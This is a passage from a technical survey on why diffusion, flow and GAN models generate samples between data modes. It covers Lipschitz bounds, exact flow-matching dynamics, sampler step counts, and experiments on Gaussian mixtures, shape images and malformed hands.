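If L equals Δ and τ is 1%, this allows at most 29 modes, while the final formula allows 546. The final formula is easier to read as a proportion, but the simplification makes it much weaker.

A corollary deals with leakage directly. If B is the probability of an action outside all the modes, then

L × B ≥ (N − 1) × (Δ/2) × φ(Φ⁻¹(τ)).

A policy that gives more than 1% probability to each of 16 modes and leaks no more than 1% must therefore have L of at least 20Δ. If the 16 modes are equally likely, Soh and Lim's bound raises this minimum to about 98Δ, because it uses each mode's actual probability rather than the threshold τ.

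### Applying the bounds to a trained policy

All these results are lower bounds on leakage, and a trained policy can leak much more. L is the generator's steepest slope anywhere, and the slope across the gap may be smaller. Suppose a generator has a slope of 5 across the obstacle but a slope of 50 somewhere else. It leaks about 8%, while the lower bound for L = 50 is only 0.8%.

Calculating the bound on leakage also requires a value for L. Tanielian and colleagues point to an algorithm that computes an upper limit on L for a given network. An upper limit always gives a valid lower bound on leakage, but the bound is weak if the limit is far too high. An estimate of L that is too low is worse, because the calculated minimum leakage can then exceed the true leakage.

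Soh and Lim estimated the policy's steepness by slightly changing 2,048 random latents and measuring how much the action changed. If a seam contains 1% of the latents, about 20 of these points fall in it. If it contains one in a million, the chance that any of the points falls in it is about 0.2%, so the estimate will probably miss the steepest part of the policy. The method is therefore least reliable for policies that produce the fewest actions between modes.

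The correction q(R) also weakens the bound. Soh and Lim used two-dimensional latents and a radius of 3, and 1.1% of such latents lie outside that radius. Subtracting this 1.1% reduces the bound for two equal modes to zero or below once L exceeds about 72W. Increasing the radius to about 5.3 reduces the correction to one in a million, but L must then hold over a larger region. Soh and Lim suggest choosing the radius that gives the strongest bound.

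In 120 dimensions, a typical latent is about 11 from the centre, so a radius of 3 would exclude nearly all of them. The radius would have to be about 12.6 to leave out only 1%.

Salmona and colleagues point out that adding dimensions can also increase the distance between modes. Two routes that are one metre apart at each of 60 time steps are √60, or about 7.7, metres apart as action chunks. A model that generates chunks therefore needs a correspondingly larger L to keep the same leakage.

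### Leak, collapse or become steeper

Soh and Lim describe a choice between hallucination and mode collapse for a policy of given smoothness. Even partial collapse greatly lowers the minimum rate of hallucination. With L = 50 and W = 0.5, a robot that goes left and right equally often hits the obstacle in at least 0.8% of runs. If it goes right only 1% of the time, the minimum falls to about 0.05%. This minimum is lower overall but higher per pass on the right, because a small group of latents has a long border for its size. Only a policy that never goes right can avoid these collisions completely.

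A steeper policy can put less probability in the gap without dropping a mode, but steepness has drawbacks. Soh and Lim note that smooth policies are associated with more stable training and that similar latents should usually give similar actions. Many GANs use spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch distances. If this holds L to 1, a generator that uses both sides of the obstacle equally must put at least 38% of its probability in the gap. Collapse to one side may then be the smaller error, and Datres and colleagues warn that methods that keep L small can push a policy towards it.

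A sampler with many steps can become steep more easily. Ten steps that each stretch distances across the seam by a factor of about 3.6 together give an L of 400,000, which is in principle enough to reduce collisions with the obstacle to one in a million.

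## Why do diffusion and flow models leak when their exact equations do not?

The velocity or score that a network learns has an exact formula when we know the data distribution. If the data consist of separate points, a sampler that follows this formula to the end puts no probability in the gaps between them. Aithal and colleagues sampled from a mixture of Gaussians using the true score instead of the trained network and saw no samples between the modes, so the leakage in their models came from the network's approximation of the score. Taking too few sampling steps can also cause leakage.

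### The exact flow between two points

Suppose that the data are −a and +a, equally often, and that the latent X₀ is a standard Gaussian number. Flow matching with straight paths trains on points of the form

Xₜ = (1 − t)X₀ + tX₁,

where X₁ is a randomly chosen data point. If X₁ is +a, then Xₜ is Gaussian with mean ta and standard deviation 1 − t. If X₁ is −a, the mean is −ta. For a point at position x, the odds of +a against −a are therefore exp(2atx/(1 − t)²) to 1. The average of the two endpoints, weighted by these odds, is the best guess of where the point is going:

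a tanh(atx/(1 − t)²).

The point has time 1 − t left to get there, so the exact velocity is

vₜ(x) = (a tanh(atx/(1 − t)²) − x) / (1 − t).

The slope of this velocity at x = 0 is

(a²t/(1 − t)² − 1) / (1 − t),

which grows without limit as t approaches 1. For a = 1, it is −1 at the start, 2 at t = 0.5, 890 at t = 0.9 and about 990,000 at t = 0.99. While the slope is negative, up to about t = 0.38, neighbouring points near the centre move closer together. After that, they move apart faster and faster.

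A point at exactly zero never moves, because the pulls toward +a and −a cancel. Trajectories cannot cross, so positive latents end at +a and negative latents at −a. The resulting map from latent to sample jumps at z = 0, the only latent that lands between the modes, and a Gaussian draw hits it with probability zero.

This does not contradict the theorem about continuous generators, because the map is continuous at every time before t = 1. Integrating the slope shows that the flow up to time t stretches small distances at the centre by a factor of

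(1 − t) exp(a²t²/(2(1 − t)²)).

For a = 1, this factor is about 600 at t = 0.8 and 3.9 × 10¹⁶ at t = 0.9. At time t, the moving points form two Gaussians with means ±ta and standard deviation 1 − t. The factor equals the minimum steepness that Salmona and colleagues derived for such a pair, so the exact flow is no steeper than necessary. Its steepness becomes infinite only at t = 1.

Kunkel (2025), in *Distribution estimation via Flow Matching with Lipschitz guarantees*, gives a general formula for the slope, which depends on how uncertain the endpoint still is. In one dimension, with straight paths, it becomes

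(t Var/(1 − t)² − 1) / (1 − t),

where Var is the variance of the possible endpoints of a point at x. Inside a broad, smooth mode, this variance shrinks roughly in proportion to (1 − t)², which keeps the slope moderate. At the midpoint between two modes, both endpoints remain equally likely until the end, so the variance stays at a². A large slope does not always indicate a gap, however. Kunkel shows that the slope also becomes very large for data spread evenly between 0 and 1, which have no gap. In that case it is negative, and the flow squeezes points together.

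### One cell for each data point

In *Tessellations of Semi-Discrete Flow Matching*, Pierret, Hurault and colleagues (2026) studied how the exact flow divides the latents when there are more than two data points. Except for a set of probability zero, every latent ends at exactly one data point, and the latents that end at the same data point form a cell. They proved that each cell is open and simply connected, meaning it is in one piece and any loop inside it can shrink to a point without leaving it.

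The proof uses a capture effect: late enough in the flow, a trajectory that comes close to a data point must end there. Before t = 1, the flow is continuous and invertible, so the latents whose trajectories have been captured by a given time form an open set. The cell is the union of these sets, so it is also open.

The two-point calculation also applies to action chunks. Pierret and colleagues showed that the part of the noise perpendicular to all the differences between data points shrinks in proportion to 1 − t and does not affect the destination. So for two equally common routes in a 120-dimensional space, only the noise along the line that joins them matters. The border between their cells is flat and passes through the centre of the noise. In the calculation, a is half the distance between the routes.

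With more points, the borders can curve. Pierret and colleagues placed three points at the corners of an equilateral triangle and a fourth at its centre. The central point's cell has three arms that extend to infinity and separate the corner cells. A trained network that blurred these borders without rearranging the cells would produce samples between the centre and a corner, but not directly between two corners. Aithal and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a grid of modes, where their model interpolated only between nearest neighbours.

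These theorems concern the exact flow, and a trained network may divide the latents into different cells. In a test on handwritten digits, however, Pierret and colleagues found that a simple network's cells closely resembled the exact ones on a two-dimensional slice of the latent space. The exact flow towards a training set can only return training examples, so a network must depart from it to produce anything new.

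### What widens the seam

The velocity is hardest to learn where the network gets the fewest training points. In the left-or-right example with demonstrations at −1 and +1, the velocity's slope at the centre is 23 at t = 0.7, and about 1.9% of the training points lie within 0.1 of the centre. At t = 0.8, the slope is 95, but only about 0.02% of the points are that close. At t = 0.9, the slope is 890, and the share is less than one in 10¹⁵. Errors near the centre then add practically nothing to the training loss, so the network's output there depends mostly on how it extrapolates from elsewhere.

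Neural networks tend to learn functions that change smoothly between modes. Aithal and colleagues compared the learned score with the true one and found that the network had smoothed the score's sharp jumps between modes, especially in the last 20 of 1,000 sampling steps. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues, 2026) reports that more samples fell between the modes when the learned score was made smoother by penalising large network weights. Training on fewer examples had the same effect.

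Large sampling steps cause leakage even if the velocity is perfect. The simplest sampler, Euler's method, keeps the velocity constant during each step. At t = 0, the position contains no information about the endpoint, so the best guess of the endpoint is the average of the data for every latent. A single step of full length therefore sends every latent to zero, and the robot always drives straight into the obstacle. A policy trained with squared error would do the same.

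With two steps, the generator becomes tanh(z), which hits the obstacle in 42% of runs. The table shows how quickly additional steps reduce this rate when the velocity is exact and the obstacle covers offsets from −0.5 to +0.5.

| Euler steps | Steepness of the whole map at z = 0 | Runs that hit the obstacle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 42% |
| 3 | 3.5 | 12% |
| 4 | 11 | 4.0% |
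| 5 | 33 | 1.3% |
| 10 | about 4,500 | 0.01% |

In this example, the step size causes little leakage with ten or more steps, so most of the remaining leakage in a trained model would come from the network. This may explain why experiments disagree about whether more steps help. Aithal and colleagues found fewer interpolated samples with more steps, but Bhosale and colleagues found no clear relationship when they varied the number from 50 to 250 on chessboard images.

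Stopping early has a similar effect to sampling coarsely. The exact velocity has 1 − t in its denominator, and theoretical analyses often stop the flow shortly before t = 1 to avoid the infinite slope. In the example, stopping at t returns two Gaussians that have not yet reached the modes and still have a standard deviation of 1 − t. The share of samples inside the obstacle is 6.7% at t = 0.8, 1.0% at t = 0.85 and 0.003% at t = 0.9, so stopping at t = 0.99 puts practically no samples there. Kunkel instead runs the flow to the end but keeps a small minimum amount of noise in the target, which also limits the slope and avoids the error from stopping early.

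### A lower bound from the score

Bhosale and colleagues tried to express the link between a smooth score and leakage as a lower bound on the density outside the support. Let x be a point outside the support and y the nearest point of the support, at distance δ. The score s is the gradient of the log density, so adding it up along the straight path from y to x gives the change in log density:

log p(x) = log p(y) + ∫₀¹ s(y + u(x − y)) · (x − y) du.

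They assume that the score is never larger than S near the support and that it changes by at most L per unit of distance. (L is the Lipschitz constant of the score here, not of the generator map.) At y, the score can lower the log density at a rate of at most S. At a fraction u of the way to x, it can have changed by at most Luδ. The integral is therefore at least −Sδ − Lδ²/2, which gives Proposition 4.1:

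p(x) ≥ C exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2),

where C is the lowest model density on the support. If S and L are small, the density cannot fall quickly outside the support.

The proposition does not establish Bhosale and colleagues' conclusion that a low L forces probability into the gap. S already limits the score along the entire path, so the log density can fall by at most Sδ, and adding the term in L only weakens this bound. L would matter if the bound replaced S with the size of the score at the starting point y. At the peak of a mode, that score is close to zero.

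Even then, the bound can be extremely loose. For the Gaussian demonstrators, with peaks at −1 and +1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the true density at the midpoint is about e⁻⁴⁹ times the density at a peak. The true score has a slope of 9,900 at the midpoint, so a bound that starts from a peak gives a factor of only e⁻⁴⁹⁵⁰. A steep score makes this bound very small, but the actual leakage may still be much larger.

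The proof also assumes that the network's output is the exact gradient of the log density of the generated samples, which may not be true of a trained model. And it applies equally to points beyond the outermost mode, so it isn't specific to gaps. The experiments with weight penalties and smaller training sets are better evidence that smoothness matters.

### Why many steps help

A velocity network with a moderate slope can still produce a very steep flow. Let Λ be the Lipschitz constant of the velocity. Two trajectories at a distance D then move apart at a rate of at most ΛD, like a debt on which interest accrues continuously. *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (2026) uses this argument to prove that a flow from time t to time u has a Lipschitz constant of at most exp(Λ(u − t)). If Λ changes over time, the limit for the whole flow is

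L ≤ exp(∫₀¹ Λₜ dt).

Kunkel shows that a velocity of λx reaches this limit, since it multiplies every distance by exactly e^λ between t = 0 and t = 1. An integral of about 4.4 therefore permits L = 80, which could reduce collisions in the collision example to about 0.5%. Reducing them to one in a million requires L = 400,000, but the integral only has to rise to 12.9.

*Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Stéphanovitch, 2026) gives a tighter limit that depends only on how strongly the velocity pulls nearby points apart, so contraction in one place cannot inflate it. In the two-point example, the exact flow reaches this limit at every time before t = 1, because a latent at zero stays where the velocity is steepest.

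Suppose a smooth network reproduces the exact slope until it reaches some maximum, then stays at that maximum. With a maximum of 5, the whole flow has an L of about 9, and a robot that uses both sides equally hits the obstacle in at least 4.5% of runs. With a maximum of 10, L is about 64 and that lower bound falls to 0.6%. With a maximum of 20, L is about 1,800 and the bound is 0.02%. A modest improvement in the network can therefore greatly reduce leakage, provided the sampler takes enough steps.

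Each Euler step of length 1/N can stretch distances by a factor of at most 1 + Λ/N. For Λ = 4.4, distances can grow in total by a factor of at most 5.4 with one step, 38 with ten steps, and 81 in the limit of very many steps. Datres and colleagues point out that in a model that has to separate modes, most of the stretching happens near the end. A fixed number of equal steps may therefore be too coarse where the velocity changes fastest.

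The same stretching magnifies errors. If the velocity at position x is 4.4x and the network adds a constant error of 0.01, every sample ends up 0.18 away from where it should be. Kunkel explains that adding fresh noise during sampling can avoid this exponential growth in the standard error bounds, because the noise stops small errors from propagating this way. Stéphanovitch proves that the discretisation error of Euler-type samplers is roughly proportional to √d/N, where d is the number of dimensions, but this result assumes that the support is convex, which excludes data with a gap.

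Soh and Lim's steepness estimates also have an upper limit, because they moved each latent by 0.01 to measure the slope. If the two modes are 2 metres apart, a jump between them appears as a slope of about 200, even if the true slope is in the millions.

### Do diffusion models escape the limit?

Salmona and colleagues compared a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model on 50,000 numbers drawn from two equally likely Gaussians with standard deviation 1. When the means were at −10 and +10, the VAE produced both modes but also many samples between them. The GAN produced few samples between the modes but missed parts of the distribution. The diffusion model reproduced both modes without either problem.

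They then measured how steep the networks were and what share of samples fell in the middle half of the interval between the two means. The GAN's generator was much steeper than the VAE's decoder, which explains why it interpolated less. Both models put about as little probability in the middle as the lower bound for their steepness allowed. The diffusion model's score network was less steep than the GAN's generator, yet the diffusion model interpolated less, probably because its sampler applies the network many times.

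An exact copy of these two Gaussians needs an L of at least e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. A trained GAN generator is unlikely to come near this, but a flow can reach it if the largest slope of its velocity averages 50 between t = 0 and t = 1.

Stretching also multiplies across the layers of a GAN or VAE, so a deep generator could in principle become just as steep. In the experiments, however, the steepness of the VAE's decoder increased only linearly with depth, and deeper GANs were much less stable. When Salmona and colleagues used spectral normalisation to keep the GAN's L below 1, the GAN concentrated on one mode. With a larger L, it began to produce both modes but became more prone to collapse. They suggest that diffusion models may do better because the network learns a separate regression target at each noise level, instead of being trained directly on the whole map from noise to sample.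 The steep map emerges only when the sampler combines the steps.

The result was similar on two image datasets. One contained about 20,000 noisy copies of a single handwritten 3 and a single 7, and the other contained all the 3s and 7s in a standard collection. The diffusion model separated the digits in both but got their proportions wrong. This is a known weakness of models that learn the score. Multiplying a density by a constant does not change the gradient of its logarithm, so the score near a well-separated mode contains almost no information about how common that mode is.

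Salmona and colleagues conclude that diffusion models "do not suffer of such limitation". This is true of the score network, which can stay fairly smooth, but not of the complete sampler, which is still a continuous map from Gaussian noise and must obey the same inequality. They did not measure how steep that map is. Their experiments show that diffusion can achieve a steepness that direct generators have trouble learning, and at that steepness the inequality allows leakage to be very small.

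### What happens when the steps are removed

A robot may need its next action within a fraction of a second, so developers want to generate a sample in one step. Euler's method is exact with a single step if every point moves along a straight line at constant speed. Training on straight paths does not guarantee such motion, because the network averages the paths' velocities and the resulting trajectories usually bend. In the two-point example, every point first moves towards the centre and then turns towards one of the modes.

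Tsimpos, Sharp and Marzouk (2026), in *One-Shot Generative Flows*, asked whether other random paths could produce a straight flow without first matching latents to data points. They require that the path's starting point and endpoint are independent and that the velocity has a finite Lipschitz constant. They give an explicit formula for such paths when the data are Gaussian, and prove several impossibility results for well-separated modes.

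In the simplest case, which is one-dimensional and has the same two-piece distribution at the start and the end, the flow cannot be straight. Trajectories of a straight flow cannot cross, so those that start in the left piece would end there, those that start in the right piece would end there, and a region between the pieces would stay empty at all times. But the random paths have independent starting points and endpoints, so some go from one piece to the other and cross that region. The flow has the same distribution as these paths at each moment, so some of its trajectories must enter the region too.

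Tsimpos and colleagues extend the result to any number of dimensions if the two pieces have different probabilities. They also prove a version for a Gaussian starting distribution and nearly separate modes, which is closer to how people use flow matching. That version covers only one dimension and requires a limit on how abruptly the random paths can move. Whether it holds in more dimensions is an open question.

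One-step generation is still possible if the latent determines the endpoint. The reflow method trains an ordinary flow, pairs each latent with the sample the flow generates from it, and trains a second flow on these pairs. In the two-point example, the second flow is straight because it moves every positive latent z directly to +1 and every negative one directly to −1. Its starting velocity must be 1 − z for positive z and −1 − z for negative z. This velocity jumps by 2 at z = 0, so straightening the flow moves the jump from the end to the beginning.

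Other methods train a network to produce the result of the whole flow directly. In both cases, a single pass through a continuous network has to provide all the steepness, as in a GAN. To keep collisions at 1% while passing the obstacle equally often on each side, a one-step generator needs a slope of about 40, whereas a velocity network that runs for many small steps needs an average slope of only about 3.7.

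## What do experiments on synthetic data and images show?

Synthetic data offer the clearest test of mode interpolation, because the experimenter knows the true density. Aithal and colleagues, who named the phenomenon, began with one- and two-dimensional data, then used pictures of simple shapes and photographs of hands. Their evidence is strong for the one- and two-dimensional data but much weaker for the hands.

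### Three modes on a line

The first dataset was an equal mixture of three Gaussians with means of 1, 2 and 3 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The midpoint between neighbouring means is ten standard deviations from each. Aithal and colleagues trained a 1,000-step diffusion model on 50,000 points and drew 100 million samples from it. Only about one draw in 500 million from the true mixture falls more than six standard deviations from the nearest mean, so a perfect copy would probably have produced no such samples. The trained model produced samples in the gaps, and they became rarer with distance from the modes.

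More training data and more diffusion steps both reduced the number of these bridge samples. Moving the third mode from 3 to 4 left far fewer samples between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2, although a generator of fixed steepness must put more probability in a wider gap. This is probably because a diffusion sampler's steepness isn't fixed. The exact flow starts to separate distant modes earlier, while there is still a lot of noise, so the sampler has more steps in which to stretch the region between them.

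Later studies reproduced the leakage at very different rates. In one dimension, Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025), in *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, found 250 of 100,000 samples between modes. Bhosale and colleagues found about 5 per 100,000, with a different spacing between the modes. In two dimensions the rates were closer, at 1.6% and 1.2%.

### Bridges between nearest neighbours

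In two dimensions, Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 100,000 points from 25 Gaussians arranged in a square grid. The bridge samples formed lines between neighbouring modes in the same row or column. This result alone could have been an artefact of how the network treats the two coordinates, since the nearest neighbours in such a grid lie along the horizontal and vertical axes.

The grid was therefore rotated into a diamond, so that the nearest neighbours lay diagonally. The bridges now ran diagonally, and no samples appeared between modes at the same height. A different type of diffusion model, the variational diffusion model, produced fewer bridge samples, especially with more training data, but did not eliminate them.

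### Is the learned score to blame?

As a control, Aithal and colleagues generated samples with the true score instead of the learned one. They saw no samples between modes, which suggests that the learned score causes them.

*Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (Ashiq, Arora and colleagues, 2026) argues that the sampler also matters. DDPM, the standard diffusion sampler, adds fresh noise at each step, while DDIM is a deterministic alternative that can skip steps. In 100,000 samples from a 25-mode mixture, DDIM produced considerably more bridge samples than DDPM with the same trained network. The difference remained when both samplers used the same steps, so skipping steps does not explain it.

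The theory assumes the exact score and no numerical error. Late in sampling, a DDIM trajectory approaches the line segment between the two nearest modes, and if it arrives close to the midpoint, it can get stuck there. The fresh noise in DDPM can push a trajectory away from the midpoint.

This theory is compatible with the control experiment. As Ashiq and colleagues note, both samplers have the same distribution at every noise level when the score is exact. If that distribution ends with almost no probability in the gap, almost no DDIM trajectories can finish there. The theory is more useful for showing where a sampler is vulnerable. Near the midpoint, a small error in the learned score can keep a trajectory from leaving, and a deterministic sampler adds no noise that could move it away.

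Using three Gaussians with means of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, Bhosale and colleagues increased leakage by smoothing the score with either a weight penalty or a smaller training set. They measured leakage by counting samples more than six standard deviations from every mean. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation, but they don't isolate smoothness, because a network with restricted weights or too little data may also get the score wrong in other ways.

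On photographs of hands, the same researchers found that score error correlated with hallucination, with an R² of 0.44, meaning that a straight-line fit on the error accounts for 44% of the variation in hallucinations. The true score of hand images is unknown, so they added known noise to images and measured how badly the network predicted it. This method captures any kind of error, including error on images that are just unusual, so the correlation offers only limited support for smoothing as the cause.

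### Two squares in one picture

In their first image experiment, Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 synthetic black-and-white pictures. Each picture had one column for a triangle, one for a square and one for a pentagon, so no picture contained the same shape twice. Each shape was present with a probability of one half. About 5% of the pictures the model generated contained a repeated shape.

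Both squares in these pictures are clear, whereas a pixel-by-pixel average of a picture with a square at the top and one with a square at the bottom would show two faint squares. Aithal and colleagues therefore looked for interpolation inside the network. They plotted the outputs of its narrowest layer with t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a flat map so that close neighbours tend to stay close. Pictures with two squares formed a region between those with a square only in the top half and those with a square only in the bottom half.

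The t-SNE map cannot establish interpolation in the representation space, although they concluded that this result "concretely confirms" it. t-SNE does not reliably preserve straight lines or the distances between clusters. A picture with two squares also shares features with both groups, so it might well appear between them whatever caused the error.

In *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*, Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on pictures that each contained one to three copies of a single shape, so a square next to a triangle was an error. They trained a VAE to find a latent dimension that controlled the shape on the left, then estimated the diffusion model's score along that dimension. For one invalid picture, the score was about zero across the invalid region, so it did not move the sample out, when it should have pushed the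 left-hand shape strongly towards becoming a triangle or disappearing.

Error rates for generated pictures of shapes depend heavily on the data and the definition of an error. Chandran and colleagues found repeated shapes in 6.0% of 1,000 generated pictures. Bhosale and colleagues also counted missing and misplaced shapes, and reported an error rate of 29.5%. When they trained on only a quarter of the data, the rate rose to 89.7%.

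### Training on generated samples

Bridge samples can multiply when a model learns from another model's output. Aithal and colleagues trained a first model on real data and each later model only on samples from the one before it. On the grid of 25 Gaussians, each generation supplied 100,000 training points for the next, and by generation 20 the modes had almost merged into one. On the shapes, the share of pictures with a repeated shape grew exponentially from an initial 5%.

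When a generative model is trained on an earlier model's output, it fits the bridge samples in that output like any other data. It therefore learns a distribution whose gaps are already partly filled, and then adds its own errors. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Aithal and colleagues found that image quality declined more slowly if they removed suspicious samples before training each new model.

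These experiments used no real data after the first generation, which is a harsh test. Bhosale and colleagues instead started with 90,000 images of playing cards and repeatedly added generated images that an automatic checker had accepted. The error rate fell from 8.0% to 1.1% over six rounds. They also used their own training method to reduce hallucinations, so the checker may not explain all of the improvement, but the result shows that training on generated data does not always make errors accumulate.

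### Are extra fingers the same error?

Aithal and colleagues trained another model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background. The hands were large and clearly visible, but the model still generated hands with missing or extra fingers, some with as many as eight. The common explanation that hands in large image collections are often small or partly hidden therefore cannot fully explain such errors.

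The evidence that these hands are bridge samples is much weaker than for the Gaussians. Aithal and colleagues relied on an analogy between a sixth finger and a second square. They also showed that a detector based on how much the predicted image fluctuates during sampling could identify many of the bad hands among about 130 labelled images. But these fluctuations show only that the model's predictions were unstable, which could have other causes. They did not identify two modes with a six-fingered hand between them, and nobody knows the true score of hand photographs, so the decisive control cannot be run. In their discussion, they call mode interpolation a "potential hypothesis" for extra fingers in large image generators.

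Triaridis and colleagues found that some malformed hands fit the hypothesis better than others. A generated hand with two thumbs, seen from the back, can be a mixture of a left and a right hand. They did not consider a hand with five fingers and no thumb an interpolation between the dataset's classes.

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, measured how often diffusion models generate the wrong number of objects or fingers. They trained models on 30,000 pictures of shapes, 30,000 rendered pictures of mugs, apples and clocks, and 5,050 photographs of hands with five visible fingers. In the first two datasets, no picture contained two objects of the same kind. A classifier removed generated hands that were too malformed to count, and automatic counters checked the remaining images. The table gives the results in per cent. Its last column, calculated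 from the paper's figures, excludes the malformed hands.

| Sampler and steps | Wrong count, shapes | Wrong count, objects | Wrong count, all hands | Malformed hands | Wrong count, countable hands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDIM, 25 | 3.5 | 10.0 | 13.0 | 18.1 | 15.8 |
| DDIM, 50 | 2.8 | 9.3 | 13.9 | 12.5 | 15.8 |
| DDIM, 100 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 14.6 | 10.6 | 16.3 |
| DDPM, 1,000 | 0.6 | 5.0 | 10.8 | 2.4 | 11.0 |

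More DDIM steps reduced errors on shapes and objects but appeared to make finger counts worse. Fu and colleagues suggest that extra steps may amplify local inconsistencies in complex images. The last column suggests a simpler explanation, which is that more steps left fewer hands too malformed to count, while the share of wrong counts among the rest hardly changed. Even so, if large sampling steps were the main cause, more steps should have fixed the fingers, and they did not.

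Better-looking images do not necessarily show the right number of fingers. FID, a standard measure of image quality, compares statistics of generated and real images. Fu and colleagues found that it closely tracked the rate of malformed hands but had no consistent relationship with counting errors.

Few studies have counted errors in images from large text-to-image models. Triaridis and colleagues asked 18 people to judge images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, released in 2022, and the participants considered 52.7% of the images hallucinated. Participants applied different thresholds, and the errors included malformed animals as well as hands. Fu and colleagues generated 5,050 hands with the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and counted only those with six or more fingers as errors, because real photographs often hide some fingers. Changing the sampler and the number of steps had similar effects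 to those in their own hand model. Neither study tested the leading image generators of 2026, so these rates are weak evidence of how often current products draw a sixth finger.

### Correct parts in the wrong combination

The main rival explanation is that a network generates each part of an image too independently of the others. *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pictures of brackets. Every training picture contained even numbers of both left and right brackets. A random sequence satisfies this rule half the time.

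With 16 brackets, the model soon learned to draw clear symbols, but it followed the rule only at the chance rate throughout training. With eight brackets, it eventually memorised training pictures, yet about a quarter of its output broke the rule. The rule is hard to learn because one bracket in a valid sequence gives no information about another until all the rest are known.

To measure how locally a network works, Lu and colleagues defined the local dependency ratio. For a region R of the image, it is

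LDR = E[ ‖∂s_R/∂x_R‖² / ‖∂s_R/∂x‖² ],

where s_R is the network's output in that region, x_R is the noisy input there and x is the whole noisy input. The double bars with the square stand for the sum of all squared derivatives, and E is the average over noisy images. A ratio of 1 means that the network ignores everything outside the region.

They applied this measure to pictures of four handwritten digits in which the top two and the bottom two had the same sum. Of the 10,000 possible combinations, 670 are valid, and they held back 200 of these from training. A U-Net, a common type of image network, had a ratio above 0.75 throughout training, and only 20.6% of its pictures satisfied the rule. A transformer reached about 90%, and its ratio fell as its accuracy rose. But fewer than 0.5% of the pictures from either network showed a valid combination from outside the training set. Choosing four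 digits at random would produce a held-back combination 2% of the time, so the transformer had memorised valid combinations instead of learning to add.

Lu and colleagues also proved that, for a simple two-layer network and rules of this kind, early training favours functions of one symbol at a time. They measured high ratios in two large image generators, FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, when generating images containing text.

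The two explanations predict different errors on the brackets. Halfway between two valid sequences that differ in two places, both of those symbols are blurred mixtures of a left and a right bracket. Local generation instead produces clear brackets in an invalid combination, which is what Lu and colleagues mostly saw after the first phase of training. A steeper generator can make the blurred region as small as we like, but it doesn't prevent invalid combinations, and half of the sequences will still be wrong if each bracket depends only on its own part of the noise.

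Local generation could also explain several results that seemed to favour mode interpolation. In the experiment of Triaridis and colleagues, a network that used only the left half of the picture would receive a valid square as input and leave it unchanged, whatever was on the right, so the score would be near zero there, as they found. Similarly, combining the thumb sides of a left hand and a right hand gives a hand with two thumbs, and combining the other two sides gives a hand with none. Local generation can account for both kinds of bad hand, including the one that did not fit interpolation between classes.

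A picture of a chessboard can have every piece drawn perfectly and still show an invalid position, such as one with two white kings. Bhosale and colleagues trained models on pictures of legal positions and checked the results automatically. In 71% of the boards from a model that worked directly on pixels, the position was invalid or the checker could not read it reliably. The figure was 11.7% for a model that worked on compressed images, so the choice of representation greatly affects how often these failures occur.

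Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, offer a third explanation, compatible with mode interpolation. They generated 128 images of hands, asked people to identify the bad ones, and measured how much each image changed when they slightly altered its latent. Bad hands tended to come from more sensitive latents. We would expect this near a seam, where the generator map is steep.

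An estimate of an image's local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which it could vary, separated good from bad hands even better. Sobieski and colleagues conclude that the model adds directions of variation that real hands do not have, such as a changing number of fingers. A bridge between two modes could be one such direction. But the test does not show how the extra directions arise, and the researchers call the root causes of hallucinations an open question.

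Working locally can also help diffusion models create new images. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, derived what happens if the network sees only a limited area around each pixel and treats all positions alike. These constraints prevent it from learning the exact score, and the model assembles new images from patches of different training images. Their formulas closely predicted the output of trained convolutional networks, with a median r² of 0.94 to 0.96 on four image datasets. A hand with six fingers could be such a mosaic, with every patch resembling part of a real hand.

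## When is interpolation between training examples useful, and when is it an error?

The score that minimises a diffusion model's training loss is the exact score of its training set, and a model that followed it would only return training examples. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) therefore concludes that any generalisation must come from the difference between the trained network and this minimiser. Adding data is not a practical way to avoid memorisation. According to *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026), a model with the exact score would need a number of examples exponential in the dimension of the data to stop memorising them.

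Trained networks approach the exact score slowly. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) reports that Bonnaire et al. and Favero et al. independently found that the number of training steps before memorisation begins is proportional to the size of the training set. One prominent hypothesis is that networks avoid memorisation because they learn a smoothed version of the exact score. Smoothing also widens the transition region between modes, so it could produce both useful new samples and bridge samples.

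### Filling in a line

Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, worked out how smoothing creates new samples. The smallest example has training points at −1 and +1, exactly as in the left-or-right problem. When the standard deviation σ of the added noise is small, the exact score at position x is approximately

(sgn(x) − x) / σ²,

where sgn(x) is −1 for negative x and +1 for positive x. It points to the nearer training point and jumps at zero. Averaging it over a window from x − w to x + w turns the jump into a ramp. Chen lets the window widen as the noise disappears, with w = 1 − κσ for some constant κ, so that w approaches half the distance between the two points.

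The path of every sample then has an exact solution. A sample that is within 1 − κσ of the centre at noise level σ ends at

x / (1 − κσ),

and every other sample ends at the nearer training point. The final distribution therefore has a spike at each training point and a continuous spread of new samples between them.

The samples between the two points can be spread very unevenly. Suppose κ is 2 and the smoothing starts when σ is 0.3. About 2.3% of samples end between the points, and 0.4% end within half a metre of the centre, where the obstacle is. If the smoothing starts only when σ is 0.1, the share between the points is still 2.3%, but only about one sample in a billion hits the obstacle, because almost no samples are still near the centre when the smoothing starts.

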